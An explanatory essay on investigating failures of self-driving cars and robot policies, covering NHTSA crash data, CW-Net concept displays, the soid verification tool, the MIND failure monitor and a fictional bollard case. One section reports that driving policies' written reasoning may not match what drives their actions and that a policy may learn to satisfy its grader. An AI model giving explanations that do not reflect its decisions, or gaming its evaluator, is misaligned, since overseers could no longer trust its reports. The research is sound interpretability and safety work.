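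Since 2021, NHTSA has required certain companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems or advanced driver assistance. These reports form the largest public record of automated-driving crashes, but they contain no saliency maps or counterfactual explanations. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 537 automated-driving incidents involving injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025.

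Even counting crashes from these records requires care because, as *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) notes, several reports can describe one crash. The researchers identified duplicates by comparing details such as the time, the vehicles' movements and the severity of injuries. After they removed these and records with missing or invalid entries, 1,477 crashes remained for the four years to June 2025. The injury field gives the highest severity that was confirmed or merely alleged.

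*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) adds that reports may be incomplete or unverified at first, and that some companies have better access to crash information than others. The counts are also not adjusted for how far each company's cars drive, so a rise could reflect more driving, worse driving or both.

Crash reports can alert an investigator to an incident, but they don't cover dangerous behaviour that causes no crash. NHTSA's first school-bus inquiry, for example, began with media coverage of a car passing a bus in Atlanta in September 2025. The document that opened the inquiry, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, cites that coverage and lists no crashes or injuries.

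## Questioning the policy after an incident

An investigator who has the records and a working copy of the software can test explanations. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes such a test with a real car. The car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the safety driver blamed the cone, but a display in the car showed "approaching stopped vehicle". The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone.

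### A cone and a cyclist

The display comes from a method called CW-Net, short for Concept-Wrapper Network. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* explains that a learned planner condenses its camera and lidar data into an internal summary of the scene and then chooses a path. CW-Net is an extra network between these two stages. It turns the summary into scores for named concepts, such as "close to cyclist", and the last stage has to choose the path from those scores. In simplified form, a planner that used to compute h(g(x)) now computes

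h′(c(g(x)))

where x is the sensor data, g produces the summary, c produces the concept scores, and h and h′ choose the path. The developers trained CW-Net on labelled driving scenes and also trained it to reproduce the original planner's decisions. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, reports that the difference in driving performance against leading algorithms was less than 1%. Tomov is one of the researchers and works for Motional, the company that supplied the car.

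CW-Net's concept scores must affect the path because they are the last stage's only input, whereas saliency maps may highlight things that don't affect it. However, a CW-Net score named "approaching stopped vehicle" may also respond to other things. And because h′ only imitates h, an engineer who adds CW-Net after a crash has to check that the modified planner makes the same mistake as the original.

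Removing the cone refuted the driver's explanation, because the car still stopped without it. It is weaker evidence that the displayed concept explains the stop, because the car would also have kept stopping if the planner had been responding to a kerb, a shadow or something else at that spot. A more direct test would be to set the "approaching stopped vehicle" score to zero, leave the other scores alone, and see whether the planned stop disappears. Tomov says that the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle because of its training data, but removing the cone cannot test whether the training data was the cause.

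The car also stopped reliably for a cyclist. The driver assumed the planner was responding to the cyclist, but the display indicated that it was not. The planner had chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and a rule-based backup had stopped the car. After seeing the display, the driver became more cautious around the cyclist. Tomov reports that follow-up analyses confirmed the backup's role, which is important because CW-Net can also miss a concept.

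The display can also show something that isn't there, as it did with the stopped vehicle near the cone, so a displayed concept doesn't prove what is on the road. It can still be good evidence about the planner, because the planner has to act on the score even when the score is wrong.

*Nature* published a later version of the research in September 2026. According to MIT News, the explanations helped the safety driver predict the car's behaviour on the test track. In larger online studies based on driving situations recorded in Las Vegas, they also significantly improved participants' predictions. Predicting the car's behaviour is a more demanding test than de Heuvel and colleagues' ranking task, in which the right answers came from the saliency map itself.

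Concepts attached to one part of a driving system cannot explain what another part does. CW-Net's concepts describe the planner, but the backup system stopped the car for the cyclist. An investigator therefore needs to find out which part produced the behaviour before choosing what to explain.

### Proving what a driving program would have done

Removing one cone tests one alternative scene. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) introduces soid, a tool that can answer a question about a whole family of scenes at once and prove the answer.

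The main example is a simulated crash. A blue car without the right of way enters a junction while a red car is signalling a right turn. The red car drives straight instead, and the two collide. The researchers trained three driving programs that all caused this crash. The "standard" program's reward heavily penalised crashes and also favoured speed. The "impatient" program's reward depended only on speed, and the "pathological" program earned most of its reward by crashing. Because all three behaved the same way, an investigator cannot tell from a record of the crash which one was driving.

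The investigator first picks the critical moment in the log, here the moment when the blue car enters the junction. The tool turns the logged facts into constraints, such as

red_car_position = 1.376 and red_car_signal = right

To ask about other scenes, the investigator loosens some of these constraints, for example by letting the signal take any of its three values or the position lie anywhere between 1.0 and 1.5. The tool excludes the recorded scene so that the answer comes from a different one.

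Next, a program runs the car's code with symbols in place of the open values. Wherever the code branches, it follows every branch that the constraints allow and records the conditions for getting there. Together, these conditions form a logical description of the code's decisions, Π. Let φ describe the family of scenes, F the recorded scene, and β a decision such as "stay put". An automated theorem prover called Z3 then handles two kinds of question:

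- Might the car have done β? Yes, if some scene satisfies φ ∧ ¬F ∧ Π ∧ β.
- Would the car have done β? Yes, if (φ ∧ ¬F ∧ Π) → β is true in every case.

A yes to a "might" question comes with a scene in which the behavior occurs, and a no to a "would" question comes with a counterexample.

The stopped three-beam robot had readings of 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4 metres. A proof can show that it would have stayed stopped for any first reading from 0 to 3 metres, because the shortest of the three readings could never have been more than 0.35 metres. Masking the first beam tests only one value in that range. A counterfactual search that fails to find a reading that would have made the robot move doesn't show that none exists, because the search may have got stuck.

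Two questions are meant to distinguish the three driving programs. The first is whether a different turn signal could have kept the blue car stationary. The second is whether the blue car would have waited if it had arrived first and the red car had not been signalling. A crash-seeking program might wait in that case, to lure the red car into the junction. The table shows the tests the researchers ran.

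| Question | Standard | Impatient | Pathological | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it decide to move? | Yes | Yes | Yes | 4 s |
| Might it have stayed put with another signal? | Yes | No | No | 8 s |
| Might it have stayed put with another signal and the red car in another position? | Yes | No | Yes | 139 to 280 s |

The answers separate all three programs, but only the answer about the signal distinguishes the standard program from the pathological one. The researchers reasoned that a reasonable driver would not wait in the second situation. However, their query also let the signal vary, and the standard program might have stayed put in some of the situations this allowed. An investigator who asked only the last question could have mistaken a reasonable driver for a crash-seeking one.

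The proofs also cover the software around the trained model. In another example, a program estimates diabetes risk from height and weight. The decision model is correct, but the surrounding code treats pounds and inches as kilograms and metres, so the program rates a high-risk person as low-risk. A counterfactual search on the model alone would miss this error. Robots run similar code before their policies, for example to reduce a lidar scan to one reading per sector.

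In *soid* (2024), Judson, Elacqua and colleagues describe an interface for people who don't program. Users select a moment with a slider, change the scene with menus, and ask whether the car might or would have moved. They still decide which scenes to ask about. Labels such as "reckless" are also the users' interpretation, which a proof about when the car moves does not establish.

The guarantees also require that the log is authentic, the code is the version that ran, and the program is deterministic. The tool holds the outside world fixed while the program makes its decision, so it can prove that the blue car would have stayed put, but not that this would have prevented a crash.

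Scale is the main obstacle to using soid on learned navigation policies. Letting the red car's position vary over a range increased the number of paths through the code from 3 to 19, and the running time from seconds to minutes. The tool does not yet support deep neural networks. Many networks contain units that output zero below a threshold, and each one is in effect a branch. A network with only 100 such units could have up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of branches, although the constraints on the scene would rule out many. Judson and colleagues suggest using specialised verifiers to handle the networks.

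### Explaining a failure from internal features

For large networks, some researchers instead look for signs of failure in the policy's internal activity. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues do this for vision-language-action models that control robot arms, but they have not tested the method on navigation (*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, 2026).

MIND uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the policy's activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. A program compares these features with recorded facts, such as "the gripper is near the bowl" or "the gripper closes next". It names a feature after a fact only if that fact is nearly always true when the feature is active. The name is then tested on new runs, where the fact must be true at least 90% of the time that the feature is active.

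If the gripper closes before it reaches a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too soon. MIND reports an early decision to close if the feature for closing next is active while the feature for being near the bowl is not.

MIND also raises an alarm when the features depart from their usual pattern. Its alarm score s is a weighted sum of measurements zⱼ, such as how often each feature has recently been active, so it splits exactly into contributions:

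s − s̄ = Σⱼ wⱼ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)

Here wⱼ is the weight of measurement j, and the bars mark averages over successful runs. The explanation consists of the largest contributions. They account exactly for the alarm, but a separate calculation moves the arm, and a measurement can predict failure without having caused it.

The alarms worked well in simulation. For the policy π0.5, they caught 99% of failures and went off in 3% of successful runs. A monitor that used all of the policy's internal activity caught 95%, with false alarms in 6%. The diagnoses were much worse. For another policy, OpenVLA, the explanation gave the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases. On a real robot that had to put a pot and its lid on a stove, it was right in 3 of 8. In simulation, a simple mechanical rule applied to the same record did about as well. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the poor diagnoses to the list of concepts,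 which doesn't cover every phase of the task.

To check whether the features influence the policy, the researchers held one feature at a high value while the simulated robot moved. On OpenVLA, this drove the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion concepts. On π0.5, strengthening a feature named for movement in one direction cut the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%, whereas strengthening random features gave 48%. The named feature was active when the arm was about to move that way, but strengthening it pushed the arm the other way, so an investigator who had only the name would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

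Inactive features need similar care, because the policy can hold information about a concept even when the feature named for it never becomes active. On the real robot, simple classifiers could recover every concept from the policy's internal activity. MIND's written note nevertheless describes the concept behind a feature that never becomes active as something the policy did not represent.

### Whether written reasoning drives the action

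Some policies produce a written account of their decision before they act. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* defines a strict test of whether this text drives the action. If someone changes "keep lane" to "turn right", the planned path must turn right, and the camera image must have no route around the text that could restore the original plan.

The researchers considered this test impractical to train on directly, so they used five consistency checks instead. These compare the scene with its description, the description with the justification, the justification with the chosen manoeuvre, and the planned path with both the manoeuvre and the justification. The researchers trained a critic network called Pinocchio to make these checks, using labels from a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. They then rewarded a driving policy for passing the checks.

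On driving data from Germany, which the policy had not seen in training, 61.4% of its responses passed all five checks, compared with 57.5% for a policy rewarded for matching expert reasoning and 43.4% for one rewarded only for accurate paths. Gemini also graded this final test, so the policy may have partly learned from the critic how to satisfy Gemini. Passing shows only that the text and the path agree. A policy could plan its path from the image alone and still write a matching explanation.

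The researchers also used an image generator to add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 street scenes. The new policy's text and path both responded to the hazard and agreed with each other in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5. These rates correspond to about five scenes and three scenes respectively, which is too few to rank the two policies.

The separate results are more useful to an investigator. The new policy's path responded appropriately in 31.8% of scenes and its text in only 18.2%. In most of the scenes where the path responded, the text did not properly account for the response. So a robot's path may have depended on a hazard even if its written reasoning leaves that hazard out. Cercola and colleagues test the connection between text and path more directly, by swapping the text and measuring how far the path moves.

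### Looking for a fault nobody suspects

In all these examples, someone already had a suspicion or a list of concepts. Engineers would also like saliency maps to reveal faults nobody has thought of. Most of the direct evidence on whether they can comes from image classifiers.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), a study led by Adebayo, describes a classifier that the researchers deliberately trained to rely on the image background. The saliency maps correctly highlighted the background, but people who saw them were unsure whether the classifier was reliable and did not reject it outright.

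The maps were less helpful with another kind of fault, mislabelled training images. The researchers trained one model with the correct label for an image and another with a wrong label for the same image. Maps from the two models looked alike under every method, so an engineer could not have used them to spot the wrong label.

A fault is harder to find when the engineer doesn't know what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) concludes that such explanations may not reveal a spurious correlation the engineer doesn't already know about. In one experiment, a classifier that estimates bone age from medical images had learned to associate a tag in the images with children who had not reached puberty. The researchers made maps for this classifier on images with and without the tag, and for a normal classifier on images with the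 tag.

All three conditions are necessary. If the tag is missing from an image, the map has no tag to highlight, and an engineer who has never thought about tags has no reason to look for images that contain one. The normal classifier is a control, because a map might highlight a conspicuous tag even if the tag doesn't affect the classifier's output.

*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) reports a more encouraging result on a narrower task. The researchers planted a false association, like a classifier's link between blue sky and aeroplanes, and found that their faithfulness tests could help identify the explanation methods that best exposed it. This helps an engineer choose a method, but the researchers already knew where the fault was.

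Greydanus and colleagues' study of Atari policies provides similar evidence, since many students failed to pick out the policy without the shortcut even when the maps highlighted the planted hint pixels. Together, these studies support using maps to check a suspected fault more than using them to discover one. Unlike someone inspecting a model in general, though, an engineer investigating an incident has the advantage of a recorded input on which the policy failed.

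### An invented incident with a bollard

The following incident and its numbers are fictional. A delivery robot is driving along a pavement with a wall on its left when its front right corner clips a steel bollard 10 centimetres wide. Its policy, which has no memory, takes 180 lidar readings, two degrees apart, and the position of the goal, and outputs a speed and a turning rate. The company has kept the scans, the commands and the exact software version.

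The engineer first replays the last three seconds, and all 60 pairs of commands match the log to within 1%. The wheel sensors show that the robot carried out the commands, and the scans show the bollard at the correct distance, so neither the motors nor the lidar caused the collision. One second before contact, with the bollard about a metre from the sensor, the policy commanded 0.6 metres per second and no turn. The engineer now knows that the policy kept the robot moving, but not why.

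Next, the engineer computes integrated gradients for the speed command at that moment, with open space as the baseline and the goal unchanged. In open space the policy drives at 1 metre per second, so the scores must sum to −0.4. The wall's readings account for −0.38 and the bollard's for −0.02. Fifty copies of the scan with realistic sensor noise give nearly the same totals, and the bollard's score for the turning command is also close to zero.

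The map suggests two hypotheses. Perhaps the policy slows only for the nearest surface, like the three-beam robot, and the wall was nearer than the bollard. Or perhaps it hardly responds to objects as narrow as the bollard. From a metre away, the bollard covers about 5.5 degrees, so only two or three beams hit it.

If the wall was masking the bollard's effect on the policy, that effect should appear once the wall is removed. If the problem is that the bollard is too narrow, it should still have little effect without the wall, and a wider object in its place should make the robot brake.

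To find out, the engineer measures the site, rebuilds it in a simulator, and confirms that the simulated scan produces the recorded command. For each test, the engineer then changes the scene and recomputes the whole scan. The boxes that replace the bollard are at the same distance and extend away from the robot's path, so a wider box does not block more of the route.

| Scene one second before contact | Speed command (m/s) |
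|---|---|
| As recorded | 0.60 |
| Bollard removed | 0.62 |
| Wall removed | 0.97 |
| Wall and bollard removed | 1.00 |
| 10 cm box instead of the bollard | 0.60 |
| 20 cm box instead of the bollard | 0.51 |
| 40 cm box instead of the bollard | 0.15 |

Without the wall, the bollard lowers the speed by only 0.03 metres per second, so the wall was not masking the bollard's effect. The map correctly attributed most of the slowdown to the wall, but blaming the wall for the collision would have been wrong. The 10-centimetre box shows that the bollard's round shape made no difference. The wider boxes support the other hypothesis, so the engineer can now say that the speed command at this moment depended strongly on the obstacle's width.

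These are responses to single scans, so one changed command does not establish that the robot would have avoided a collision. The bollard covers more beams as the robot approaches, so the policy might brake just in time. The engineer therefore runs a closed-loop test that starts five seconds before contact, with 100 runs per scene and small random differences in starting position and sensor noise.

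The robot hits the bollard in 84 runs and the 40-centimetre box in none, though zero hits in 100 runs is still compatible with a true collision rate of about 3%. With the wall removed, the robot hits the bollard in 88 runs. On a test track with foam copies, it hits the bollard in 8 of 10 runs and the box in none.

The engineer can now report that, in this situation, this version of the policy barely slowed for a post 10 centimetres wide and would probably have avoided an object 40 centimetres wide in the same place. The report should not claim that the robot failed to detect the bollard, because the scans contained it, or that the policy ignores all narrow objects, because the engineer tested only one post at one site.

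The training records contain no obstacle narrower than 30 centimetres, which probably explains the policy's behaviour. To test that, the engineer would retrain the policy several times with narrow posts added to the data and the same number of times without them, then repeat the closed-loop test on both sets of policies. If the policies trained with posts still clip the bollard, the gap in the training data was not the whole cause.
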